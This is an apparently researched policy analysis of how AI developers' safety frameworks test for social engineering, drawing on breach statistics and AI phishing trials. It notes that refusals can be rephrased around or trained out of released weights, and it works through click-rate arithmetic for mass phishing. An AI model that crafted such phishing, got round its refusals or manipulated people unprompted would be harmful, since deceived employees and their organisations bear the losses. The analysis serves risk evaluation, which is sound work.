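A refusal test for social engineering measures how willing a model is to help, not how skilled it is at deceiving people. Testers send the model requests, such as one for a message that would trick somebody out of a password, and count how many it declines. A model that declines 99 requests out of 100 may still write an excellent message for the one it accepts, which is all an attacker needs, while a model that accepts every request may write messages that fool nobody.

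A claim that a model is unable to do something has to hold even with no safeguards in place, because attackers can rephrase a request or, if a company has released the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), train the refusals away. A high refusal rate is evidence that the safeguards work, at least against the requests in the test, but not that the model lacks the skill.

Refusals can also spoil a test of ability. If a model declines to play the attacker and the testers record that as a failure, they will mistake its refusal for an inability to deceive people. A proper test needs a version of the model that cooperates.

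### Would every fluent model be a cyber threat?

Almost any current model can write a plausible email from an IT department. Critics can say that if this counts as a cyber capability, the category covers every chatbot on the market and no longer helps anyone decide which models need extra safeguards. Filters would also inconvenience legitimate users, because a request for help with a fake invoice reminder looks much like a request for help with a real one, and most people who want a persuasive email have honest reasons.

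Part of the answer is that developers can test for a skill without treating every trace of it as dangerous. Technical tests already work this way. DeepMind's benchmark included two tasks so simple that they only checked whether the model could follow instructions, and no one treated solving them as a sign of danger. A test of deception could also have levels, from writing a generic message to holding a live conversation with a suspicious employee, or keeping up an impersonation for days while using the access gained. A developer could set its threshold near the top of that range.

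Meta's threshold for scams, for example, is demanding. It requires a model to automate a whole fraud, including winning the victim's trust, working across several platforms and moving the money, for much less than criminals charge for the same service. A model that merely writes well falls far short of it. Some object that criminals can already do all this, but because the threshold is set against black-market prices, a model that saves them nothing wouldn't qualify.

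The objection still has some force, because a scale of deceptive skill is useful only if more skill leads to more successful attacks, and establishing that requires trials with real people. If a mediocre message works almost as well as a brilliant one, a developer would learn little about harm from the upper levels of the scale, and most fluent models would be about equally useful to a phisher. A new model would then add hardly anything to the danger, as defenders of purely technical tests have argued.

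That would be a reason to leave phishing out of the thresholds, but it would also make claims of inability harder to defend. If mediocre deception is enough to get a login, and a login is enough to cause a given harm, then a developer can't say that its fluent but technically weak model couldn't help cause it. The developer could still argue that the model adds little to what attackers already have, but that is a claim about uplift and needs different evidence.

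## The view that manipulation is a separate risk

Some people treat manipulation as a separate risk because a model that can talk an employee out of a password may also be able to talk a pensioner out of their savings or change how someone votes. Testers who looked at deception only as a way into computer systems could miss a model that does most of its harm elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) has separate sections on cyberattacks, on influence and manipulation, and on criminal uses of AI-generated content such as scams, and a model that deceives well could make all three worse.

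Manipulation is also tested differently from hacking. A hacking test needs a target system and a program to score the result, while a manipulation test needs volunteers, a comparison group and a debriefing.

Manipulation also requires different safeguards from technical hacking. A filter that recognises exploit code is little use against a manipulative message, because the harm depends on who sends it and whether it is true. An AI developer may have to look for patterns across many conversations and accounts to catch the sender. Defences outside the AI developer's control differ too. A software maker can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but every organisation has to train its own staff to resist manipulation.

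Separate grades also stop a low result in one area from hiding a higher one in another. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, rated models green, yellow or red in 2025, none reached yellow for cyber offence, but most did for persuasion and manipulation.

### How the frameworks separate them

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 as a "Critical Capability Level", its term for a threshold at which a model without safeguards may raise the risk of severe harm. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers three kinds of misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably cause additional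 harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change a lot.

Google DeepMind recommends the same level of protection against model theft for cyber and for manipulation, but gives different reasons. For cyber, it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. For manipulation, it argues that harm would come more slowly and that society could defend itself. The argument about manipulation fits a propaganda campaign better than the Odido call, where the data was stolen within an hour.

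The April 2026 version also introduced lower thresholds, for harm that is significant but not severe. In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the think tank GovAI welcomes them because they make the company act earlier. But they cover only weapons and a model's ability to evade human oversight. If a model made thefts like the one at Odido common without causing a catastrophe, it would cross no lower threshold, because neither the cyber category nor the manipulation category has one.

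The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow to comply with the AI Act, also treats cyber offence and harmful manipulation as separate risks. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers the most advanced models, lists both alongside loss of control and weapons risks. A developer that follows the code therefore has to address manipulation even if it doubts that the risk is severe.

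In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the Shanghai laboratory used different tests for cyber skill and persuasion. It measured cyber skill with capture-the-flag tasks and 32 simulated environments built around real software flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest in those environments, with 0.335 out of 1. The harder environments add harmless machines, chains of targets and web firewalls, but the description mentions no employees. For persuasion, the researchers had models talk to other models and measured how far opinions moved.

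### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI used to track persuasion as well. By April 2025 its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month the company dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and stopped testing for it specifically. It also left persuasion out of its research categories, which cover risks that need more study before the company can set thresholds.

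OpenAI explained that the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The five criteria are that a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and that its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these persuasion did not meet. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with persuasion through rules on political use of its products and investigations of misuse.

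Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue rather than a core risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to respond but argues that this doesn't relieve the company of responsibility.

OpenAI's criteria exclude political persuasion more easily than intrusion by deception, because public opinion usually shifts slowly and opponents can respond, whereas the theft of a customer database cannot be undone. A model that made thousands of convincing calls for a few dollars might meet the "net new" criterion, even though criminals were already deceiving help desks before 2021, OpenAI's baseline. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if existing tools could not achieve it at the same scale, at the same cost or for the same attacker.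 It is much less clear whether the resulting harm would meet OpenAI's definition of severe, since the Odido theft fell far short of it.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published policies in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the EU code and a Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. It also sets a far lower bar for harm, which a single incident meets if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI has defined capability tiers for the other three categories but not for manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

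That preference makes sense for influence campaigns run on OpenAI's own service, where the company can monitor the accounts. It doesn't help a developer that wants to claim its model lacks the ability, because monitoring is a safeguard and doesn't show what the model can do. It also doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

OpenAI has not reversed the 2025 decision. It still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 it promised to revise the framework, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is about monitoring, alignment and security, and does not mention persuasion.

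### What persuasion tests measure

The usual test of manipulation measures how much a participant's stated view changes from before a conversation to after it. Google DeepMind told reporters that its new manipulation tests included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

Google DeepMind (2026) published the design of such a study in March. Researchers measured each participant's attitude, then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group used no AI, and the other two interacted with a model the researchers had steered, explicitly in one group and less explicitly in the other. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and checked whether participants would act on them. The group without AI served as a control, because people's answers can shift for reasons unrelated to the model.

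Google DeepMind scores efficacy (whether the manipulation works) separately from propensity (how readily the model tries it). Like refusals, a low propensity is little reassurance about misuse if efficacy is high. Propensity matters more for the risk that a model will manipulate people without being asked.

Tests between two models are cheaper and need no volunteers. Liu and colleagues evaluated ten recent models this way and found the newer reasoning models considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. They also developed a training method to make models less vulnerable to persuasion, which reduced opinion-shift scores by up to 62.36%. Because retraining the listener can change the score this much, a high score against one model is weak evidence of how well the persuader would do against a person.

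In other simulated conversations, one model plays a fraudster, another has some imaginary money, and testers record how often the second model pays. This is closer to intrusion because the fraudster succeeds only if the target acts. But the target loses nothing real by paying, and it is no better a stand-in for an employee than the simulated victim in Meta's phishing test.

### Would the score predict a password reset?

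An impostor can get a help desk employee to reset a password without changing the employee's mind about anything important, because the employee already wants to help locked-out colleagues and only has to believe that the caller is one. The Odido caller succeeded with internal jargon and a plausible technical problem. A model might do this well even if it is mediocre at changing people's views on tax policy, and a model that is very good at debate might still fail because it doesn't recognize an abbreviation.

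Averages are another difficulty, because an opinion study typically reports how far a whole group moved, while an intruder may need only one person. As a made-up example, if 5% of employees would comply with a model's request and calls were independent, the model would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 calls (1 − 0.95²⁰), even though the typical employee would refuse. Real calls aren't independent, because a failed one can alert the company, although the alert at Odido didn't help.

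Some skills, such as noticing a listener's doubts and responding to them, should be useful both in a political conversation and in a call to a help desk, so persuasive ability probably carries over in part to intrusion by deception. A high persuasion score is therefore a reason to test a model for intrusion by deception, but a low score is weak evidence that the model would fail at it. Researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of test and compare the rankings to find out how closely the two abilities are related.

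If the rankings were very different, the argument for a separate category would be somewhat weaker, because it relies on the same ability being used for fraud, politics and intrusion. If these depend on different skills, a single manipulation score can't represent all of them, and testers would need to measure deception in each setting anyway.

### Between the two assessments

Separate categories can also leave a gap. The team responsible for manipulation risk may treat a call to a help desk as a cyber matter because the caller wants access to a computer system, while the cybersecurity team may treat it as manipulation because the caller exploits no software. Each team could then report a low risk in good faith. The table shows how an Odido-style call would fit three of the frameworks.

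| Framework | Under cyber | Under manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The category covers help with preparing or carrying out a cyberattack, so the call could count, but the threshold does not mention deception | One employee typing in one code is hardly a systematic and substantial change in beliefs and behaviour |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | The tiers could cover the call as part of an automated operation, but their examples do not mention deceiving people | The definition is broad, but its examples are influence operations, election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion |
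| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The tests involve software flaws and hidden strings | The tests measure changes of opinion in conversations between models |

The Shanghai framework mentions social engineering under another category, collusion, in which several AI agents work together to steal money or information. Liu and colleagues did not include collusion among the five risks they reassessed in 2026. A single model that deceives an employee does not clearly fit any of the framework's categories.

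Defenders of separate categories can reply that the categories only organise the work, and that a developer can combine the results in one threat model, a description of who might cause a harm and by what steps. Google DeepMind's method already allows for this. The company says it sets thresholds by identifying the main paths to severe harm and then working out the minimum abilities a model would need for each. One of those paths could start with a deceptive phone call and end with a database breach.

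OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly covers social engineering under Long-range Autonomy, one of its research categories. The category is defined as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and it includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". But research categories have no capability thresholds, and because this one concerns models that act by themselves, it leaves out a criminal who directs a model and uses it only to converse with the victim.

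In the simplest combined estimate, the chance of a successful attack is the chance of getting a login by deception multiplied by the chance of finishing the attack with that login. If the first were 30% and the second 50%, the result would be 15%, even for an AI model that could almost never break in through software. Opinion scores can't be used in this calculation, because the manipulation test has to end with a particular kind of access and the cyber test has to begin with the same kind. If the model talked a junior clerk out of a password, starting the cyber test from an administrator's account would overstate the danger.

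The multiplication also leaves out any deception after entry. Measuring that would require a cyber range that includes people or convincing simulations of them.

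## How many breaches depend on deceiving people

Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches for its 2026 report and recorded deception, at any stage of the attack, in 21% of them. People who want cyber tests to include social engineering often say that most breaches involve phishing, pretexting or a manipulated insider, which these figures, the best known on the subject, don't support. If most breaches did, a test without people would leave out the main way organisations lose data. The word "most" seems to come from the same report's finding that 62% of breaches had a "human element".

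### What the human element includes

The "human element" category covers breaches in which someone's action played a part, whether or not anyone deceived them. The 2026 report gives the total and refers readers to earlier editions for discussion. In 2025 the total was 60%, and DomainTools (2025), which contributes data to the report, published the breakdown: credential abuse in 32% of breaches, social actions in 23%, errors in 14% and malware interaction in 7%.

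Only the social actions are deception by definition. Credential abuse means an intruder used someone else's login details, which may have come from a phishing page, malware or an old data leak. Errors are mistakes such as sending records to the wrong person. Malware interaction means opening a malicious attachment or downloading malicious software. Attackers often disguise these files, so it seems fair to count much of this as deception too.

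The four shares add up to 76% because one breach can have several components. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) gives the example of phishing that steals a password the intruder then uses. Deception was recorded in at most 30% of breaches that year, or half of those with a human element, even if social actions (23%) and malware interaction (7%) never overlapped. At least 16% of breaches (60 − 23 − 14 − 7) were in the human-element category only because an intruder had used stolen credentials.

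The figures were similar in 2026. Social actions occurred in 21% of breaches, and these breaches make up at most about a third of the 62%. Intruders used stolen credentials in 36% of breaches.

The human-element total also depends heavily on the formula. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* excluded malicious insiders because the figure was meant to cover breaches that security training could prevent, and training isn't expected to stop people who steal from their employer on purpose. That lowered the year's figure from 76% to 68%. A year later, Verizon refined the calculation again and put the same year at 61%, so changes in the formula alone lowered the figure by 15 percentage points.

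The current formula for the 62% figure excludes malicious insiders, such as an employee who sells a password. Including them would still not support the claim about most breaches, because under 4% of breaches in the 2026 data involved deliberate misuse of access. The most common motive for that misuse was convenience, as when someone emails company files home to keep working.

Readers can easily get the wrong impression. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) lists the 62% under staff training and names social engineering, pretexting and user error as major contributors, but puts credential abuse under a separate heading. Verizon says on its own web page that hackers are moving from tricking people to exploiting systems, then says a few paragraphs later that the most frequent causes of breaches "heavily involve the human element".

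### How the intruders got in

The share of breaches that began with deception is a better figure for this debate. To calculate it, Verizon sets aside errors and deliberate misuse, which leaves about 20,000 breaches. Intruders got in through software flaws in 31% of these, phishing in 16%, stolen credentials in 13% and pretexting in 6%. Phishing and pretexting, the two kinds of deception, add up to 22%. Most voice phishing counts as pretexting because the attacker talks to the victim.

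The same report also sorts breaches into patterns by the typical attack they most resemble. The social engineering pattern covers 16% of breaches in the text and 17% on the cover (the count is 3,814, which rounds to 17%). This is lower than the 21% with social actions because breaches in other patterns can also involve deception. For example, an attack that starts with a phone call and ends with ransomware across the network may look more like what Verizon calls a system intrusion.

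Small changes in the categories can affect how much deception the statistics show. The 2026 edition was the first to track pretexting as a separate way in. Without that change, the share for stolen credentials would have been 16% instead of 13%, so about half of the pretexting cases would have been counted as stolen credentials. An intrusion like the one at Odido could easily have been among them, and the statistics would not have shown that it involved a phone call.

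### Deception that the figures miss

The true share of breaches that depend on deception is probably higher than 22%, mainly because investigators often can't tell where a stolen password came from. Verizon notes that a password used in credential abuse may come from an earlier phishing attack that nobody noticed or that took place outside the organisation's view. But criminals also collect passwords with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from a computer, and they reuse passwords from old breaches.

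The person who steals a login may not be the one who uses it. Brokers sell access to companies' systems, and Verizon found that an ordinary user's account typically cost around $700 and an administrator's around $1,300. A buyer doesn't have to deceive anyone, even if the seller did. This somewhat supports the view that attackers who are bad at deception can still get a foothold, though we can't tell from the price whether the account belongs to a company they want to attack.

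If every stolen credential in the 2026 data had come from deception, deception's share of breaches would rise from 22% to 35%. The four tracked routes cover only 66% of the breaches, so to reach a majority, deception would also have to account for nearly half of the remaining third. The data do not rule this out, but nobody has shown it.

Breaches through suppliers make it even harder to count how many depend on deception. Verizon found that a third party played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, but this figure includes flaws in software the victim had bought as well as break-ins at suppliers. When an intruder tricks a supplier's employee and then takes data belonging to a hundred customers, each customer may record a compromised supplier, though none of their own employees was deceived. A single flaw in a popular product can likewise produce hundreds of breaches. Because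 the statistics count victims, they are a poor measure of how many separate times an attacker had to deceive someone or write an exploit.

### Other datasets

Other organisations count different cases and get different shares. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports the results of IBM's study of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

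| Dataset | Cases | Deception recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | About 20,000 breaches, without errors and deliberate misuse | Phishing 16%, pretexting 6% |
| Mandiant, all investigations | Intrusions where investigators identified the way in | Voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6% |
| SecurityWeek, on Mandiant's cloud cases | Intrusions into cloud systems | Voice phishing 23%, email phishing 15% |
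| Security Management, on IBM's study | 602 breached organisations | Voice and text-message phishing 17%, impersonation such as posing as help-desk staff 13% |

Mandiant's overall result is close to Verizon's. Software exploits come first at 32%, and the two kinds of phishing add up to 17%. Some of the smaller categories may also include cases of deception. In 10% of cases the intruder used a foothold that a different group had established, and Mandiant does not classify those cases by the first group's method. "Stolen credentials", at 9%, typically includes cases where the first trace of the intruder is a login with a valid password. Another 8% came through compromised or malicious websites, some of which trick visitors into downloading something.

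In cloud intrusions, the order is reversed. Exploits accounted for only 6%, while voice and email phishing together made up 38%. SecurityWeek attributes the large share of voice phishing mostly to two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. Insiders accounted for another 14%. Counting all of them as manipulated, bribed or planted brings the total to 52%, so the claim about most breaches comes close to being true for cloud systems. One plausible reason is that a company renting cloud software relies on the provider to fix its flaws, which leaves the company's logins as the easier target. The figures may also partly reflect a year of heavy activity by those two groups.

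IBM's two categories add up to 30% of breaches if no breach belongs to both, which is the highest share in any of the broad datasets. Neither category is email phishing. However, IBM studied only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records. It would have excluded the Odido theft, which affected more than six million people, about fifty times the upper limit.

The figures depend as much on who reports breaches as on how the breaches happened. Mandiant's figures cover only targeted attacks that specialist investigators were called in to examine. Verizon combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigators. In 2024 it gained contributors who record breaches that organisations must disclose by law, and the share of breaches caused by people inside the organisation rose from 20% to 35%. Almost three-quarters of those were errors. Employees had probably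 been making such mistakes all along, but fewer of the mistakes had been included in the data.

The result also depends on which industries the victims are in. In Verizon's 2026 figures, 22% of breaches in education began with phishing, compared with 13% in manufacturing, where 38% began with software flaws.

### The rise of software flaws

Over three editions of Verizon's report, software flaws went from well behind stolen credentials to first place.

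| Edition | Human element | Social engineering pattern | Way in: software flaws | Way in: stolen credentials | Way in: phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 68%, later recalculated as 61% | 22% | About 15% | 31% | About 15% |
| 2025 | 60% | 17% | 20% | 22% | 16% |
| 2026 | 62% | 17% | 31% | 13% | 16% |

Under the newer formula, the share of breaches with a human element barely changed, while the share involving software flaws doubled. This can happen because a breach can count in both categories. If an intruder gets in through a software flaw and later uses a stolen password, the breach counts as having a human element even if nobody was deceived.

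Verizon links the rise to organisations struggling to keep up with repairs. In 2025, the typical organisation had to fix 16 flaws from a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, up from 11 the year before. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws found in their systems, down from 38%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Some of the change may come from how Verizon collects its data. For the 2025 edition, Verizon used only a sample of the ransomware cases it had, so that they would not dominate the data. For 2026 it collected much more bulk data on extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware groups. A campaign that exploits one flaw at hundreds of companies adds hundreds of breaches to such a dataset. The drop in stolen credentials is also partly due to the new pretexting category, without which the drop would have been from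 22% to 16%.

Still, Mandiant, like Verizon, ranks software exploits as the most common way in, and has done so for six years running. In its investigations, email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to second place. Mandiant refined its categories for 2025 to separate live conversation from messages, so the last part of the fall in email phishing may be exaggerated. Attackers who deceive people seem to be succeeding less often by email and more often through live conversation.

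### What a frequency can show

These counts show that deception works. Verizon's 21% amounts to roughly 4,700 breaches in one year, many at organisations that had presumably trained their staff to expect deception. Anyone who claims that an AI model could not help an intruder get into a company therefore has to account for deception, whether or not it is the most common route.

The percentages of breaches that involve deception don't show how often deception succeeds when somebody tries it. In an appendix to Verizon's 2026 report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to treat the report's percentages as probabilities, because failed attacks and undetected breaches never enter the data. In a hypothetical example, phishing and software flaws each lead to 100 breaches, but the phishers send two million emails while the other attackers target 200 servers. Both methods account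 for the same share of breaches, but phishing succeeds 0.005% of the time and attacks on software flaws succeed 50% of the time.

The frequencies are also weak evidence about the worst attacks, because a breach that exposes a few hundred records counts as much as one that exposes six million. Verizon says that pretexting was the first step in a significant number of high-profile ransomware cases, but it also found in 2025 that attackers seeking to spy, who include some of the most capable, got in through software flaws in about 70% of their breaches. The cost figures are also inconclusive. Security Management presents impersonation as the method behind the most damaging breaches in IBM's study, but the average costs it gives, $5.29 million for voice and text-message phishing and $5.23 million for impersonation, are both below the $6 million average for all breaches. None of these datasets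 contains enough catastrophes on the scale described in AI developers' frameworks to show how such attacks usually begin.

Frequency figures also cannot show whether AI makes deception more effective. Phishing's share of breaches has stayed at about 15% or 16% for three editions of Verizon's report while attackers adopted AI writing tools, and Verizon suggests that the tools may not be raising the success rate against organisations. That is a reasonable reading, but the share would also stay flat if phishing claimed more victims and breaches by other routes grew just as fast. Isolating the effect of AI would take controlled trials like those the Frontier Model Forum describes.

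## Whether persuasive skill is what makes phishing work

Controlled trials suggest that persuasive skill makes phishing more successful, but an attacker who lacks it can often compensate by writing to more people. If other factors, such as the number of messages sent, matter as much as skill, an AI model that is only a mediocre persuader may still be dangerous, and its score on a persuasion test would be a less reliable guide to how dangerous its phishing is.

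A successful deception depends on several other things. The attacker needs information about the target, such as their job and current projects, and an identity the target will accept, such as a colleague or a conference organiser. The wording has to sound right and give the target a reason to act. More attempts improve the attacker's chances, because one success may be enough. The organisation's procedures also have to allow what the attacker requests, since an attacker can't talk an employee into resetting a password if the employee has no power to reset it.

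Persuasive skill accounts for the wording of a phishing message and for some of the judgement about whom to impersonate and which facts to use. An attacker can get the rest from a search engine, a mailing list or a badly run help desk.

### The Braunschweig experiment

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran the first large trial of personalised phishing by AI at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, USENIX Security 2026). They searched the web for the email addresses of 7,741 employees and found public information about 4,010 of them. An AI system wrote a personal email to 3,310 of these people, and a phishing researcher wrote to 100 by hand. The remaining 600 received a generic email, as did the 3,731 employees the researchers found nothing about. About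 half of the generic emails used a password-reset template written by people, and the other half used a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

The AI system ran small open models on a single graphics processor. A version of Meta's Llama picked out facts from the first five search results, a DeepSeek model turned them into a profile, and Microsoft's Phi-4 chose an invented sender to suit the recipient and wrote the email. This cost about $120, or three cents per email. The human writer used the same invented senders, spent five minutes reading about each recipient and two minutes writing, and needed almost 12 hours for 100 emails.

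| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of the emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, like the other three rates, it would be 10.4%.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because the personalised emails went only to people with a public profile, while most of the generic ones went to people without one. Among people with a public profile, 32 of 547 clicked on a generic email, or 5.9%, and the rate for personalised emails was about 1.8 times as high. Some of that difference may be due to the topic, because the personalised emails were mostly about things like conferences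 and collaborations, which may interest academics more than a password or a survey does.

More information about a person did not make the AI's emails work better. Czybik and colleagues divided people into three groups by the length of the profile the AI had compiled. Of those with the shortest profiles, 12.7% clicked on a personalised email, compared with 6.3% of those with the longest. Generic emails got 5.5% in both groups, which suggests the difference isn't just because well-known academics, who tend to have longer profiles, are more careful. That comparison is rough, since there were only ten clicks on generic emails in each group. The researchers think that when given a lot of material, the models paraphrased it and lost the specific details that make an email feel personal.

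The best evidence for skill is the gap between the AI and the human writer. Both worked from the same kind of public information and used the same senders, yet the human got 2.4 times as many clicks per email. With only 99 recipients, the human's true click rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's rate. The result comes from one expert at one university, so it doesn't show how much better people are than AI in general.

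The university probably lowered the trial's click rates by sending all staff a warning and training material a week before the first emails, and by having run similar exercises in the past. The researchers put their mail server on the spam filter's safe list, which could have raised the rates, but when they ran 3,949 emails through the filter, it flagged only one. The experiment ended at the click, so it doesn't show how many people would have given away a password.

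### Why a smaller trial found 54%

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found far higher click rates among 101 volunteers, whom they randomly divided into four groups. Text adapted from ordinary spam got 12% of recipients to click. An email by human experts got 54%, as did emails that AI researched and wrote by itself. The rate was 56% when people checked the AI's work and corrected it where needed. GPT-4o did most of the research and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails, for about four cents each.

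The setting explains much of the difference from Braunschweig. The volunteers had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, so an unexpected message was less suspicious than it would be at work. They had also told the researchers their university and field of study, which helped the AI find the right person. At Braunschweig, the system started from an email address, and the recipients had just received a warning about phishing.

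Better models probably explain some of the rest. The human-written emails did two to three times as well as their counterparts at Braunschweig (12% against 4% for the generic ones, and 54% against 24% for the experts'). No AI model was involved in those, so the difference must come from the recipients, the setting or the emails themselves. The AI-written emails did more than five times as well as those at Braunschweig. If the setting multiplied every rate by two or three, a factor of about two is left for the stronger models and their better information. This calculation is crude, but the two trials seem to conflict less than their headline figures do.

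The two 54% results don't show that AI had become exactly as good as the experts. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind a 54% result could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. A formatting mistake also affected 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13. The comparison was also uneven because the experts had written one email to suit a wide range of researchers, while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

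### A story that fits

Polished wording is probably the easiest part of a deception for AI to supply. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails at a university with about 9,000 staff and student workers, and found that those written by AI were as effective as those written by communications professionals. The two generic emails at Braunschweig also did about equally well. If fluent text were enough, a more persuasive model would have little to add.

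The right facts about a target can make a phishing email more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The workers knew that the emails were simulated. Each saw messages at four levels of detail. The least detailed named only the workplace, while the most detailed also mentioned the person's job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. Workers said they would open the link in 32% of the least detailed messages and 43% of the most detailed. Their ratings of how convincing the messages were rose from 57 to 64 out of 100.

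Wrong details had the opposite effect. When participants explained their ratings, about a third of their comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was vague or didn't match their work. One participant, whose email asked them to fetch some lesson plans, replied, "I don't do lesson plans." Of the 62 comments about the medium, 58 were negative, because people expected such a request to come by phone or through a workplace chat. Another participant dismissed a message because "we are not sent emails to update the accounts ourselves". To avoid that objection, the attacker would have needed to know how the company normally does things, as the Odido caller did, rather than write better prose.

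An email's topic can matter more than personal detail. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. The failure rate ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, while training reduced failures by only 1.7% on average. The researchers concluded in their slides for the Black Hat security conference, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, that whoever controls the lures controls the failure rate.

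The human-written generic email at Braunschweig was a password reset, the kind of message that did worst at the healthcare organisation. A better generic topic might have matched or beaten the AI's personalised emails. The organisations differ too much to be sure, but an attacker may gain as much by copying a topic that works as by learning to write persuasively.

Choosing a story that people will believe is arguably a persuasive skill too, but opinion-change tests don't measure it. In those tests, the model is given a position to argue for, whereas a phisher has to work out what the target is already inclined to do.

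### Many targets

If an attacker writes to N people and each clicks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that nobody clicks is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one click is then 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table applies this formula to the Braunschweig click rates, with the two generic emails combined.

| Click rate | 3 targets | 20 targets | 100 targets | Targets needed for a 95% chance |
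|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (generic) | 11% | 55% | 98% | 76 |
| 10.0% (personalised by AI) | 27% | 88% | over 99% | 29 |
| 24.2% (personalised by hand) | 56% | over 99% | over 99% | 11 |

The last column shows that the expert needs 11 targets to be almost sure of a click, while someone with a generic template needs 76. An attacker who only wants some employee's account at a company with thousands of staff can make up for that difference by sending another 65 emails, which costs next to nothing. But if only three people can approve a large payment, the expert has a 56% chance of getting at least one of them to click, compared with 11% for the sender of the template. Skill is therefore most valuable when few people have the access that the attacker wants.

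The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Some employees are more gullible than others, which doesn't affect the result if the attacker picks different people at random, but does if the attacker keeps trying the same person. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. The average click rate was 12.47%, but people who had clicked on the previous email clicked again 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people.

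If each of ten emails to one person had the average chance of being clicked, independent of the others, the chance of at least one click would be 74%. Hydari and colleagues measured a lower click rate after each email a person ignored, and using that rate reduces the chance to about 63%. In the healthcare trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once over the ten campaigns, according to SC Media UK. Repeated attempts still work, but each one adds less than independence would imply because the people who have not yet clicked are harder to fool.

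Employees can also protect each other. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long trial at a company, used a procedure designed to reduce the risk that staff would warn one another about the tests. A real attacker faces the same risk, and it grows with the number of targets. In the data from Hydari and colleagues, people reported 5.62% of the emails. By the same formula, an attacker who writes to 20 people has a 69% chance that at least one of them reports it, and with 100 people a report is almost certain. A report helps only if someone acts on it before the intruder does, but the risk still gives a careful attacker a reason to send a few good messages rather than many poor ones.

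### From a click to an entry

A click doesn't by itself give an attacker access, because the person may close the page or the browser may block it. In the simulations that also asked for login details, Hydari and colleagues found that 2.99% of people submitted them, far below the average click rate of 12.47%. (The two figures cover different sets of emails, so dividing them doesn't give the share of clickers who submit a password.) At a 2.99% submission rate, an attacker would have a 46% chance of getting at least one password from 20 people and a 95% chance from 100.

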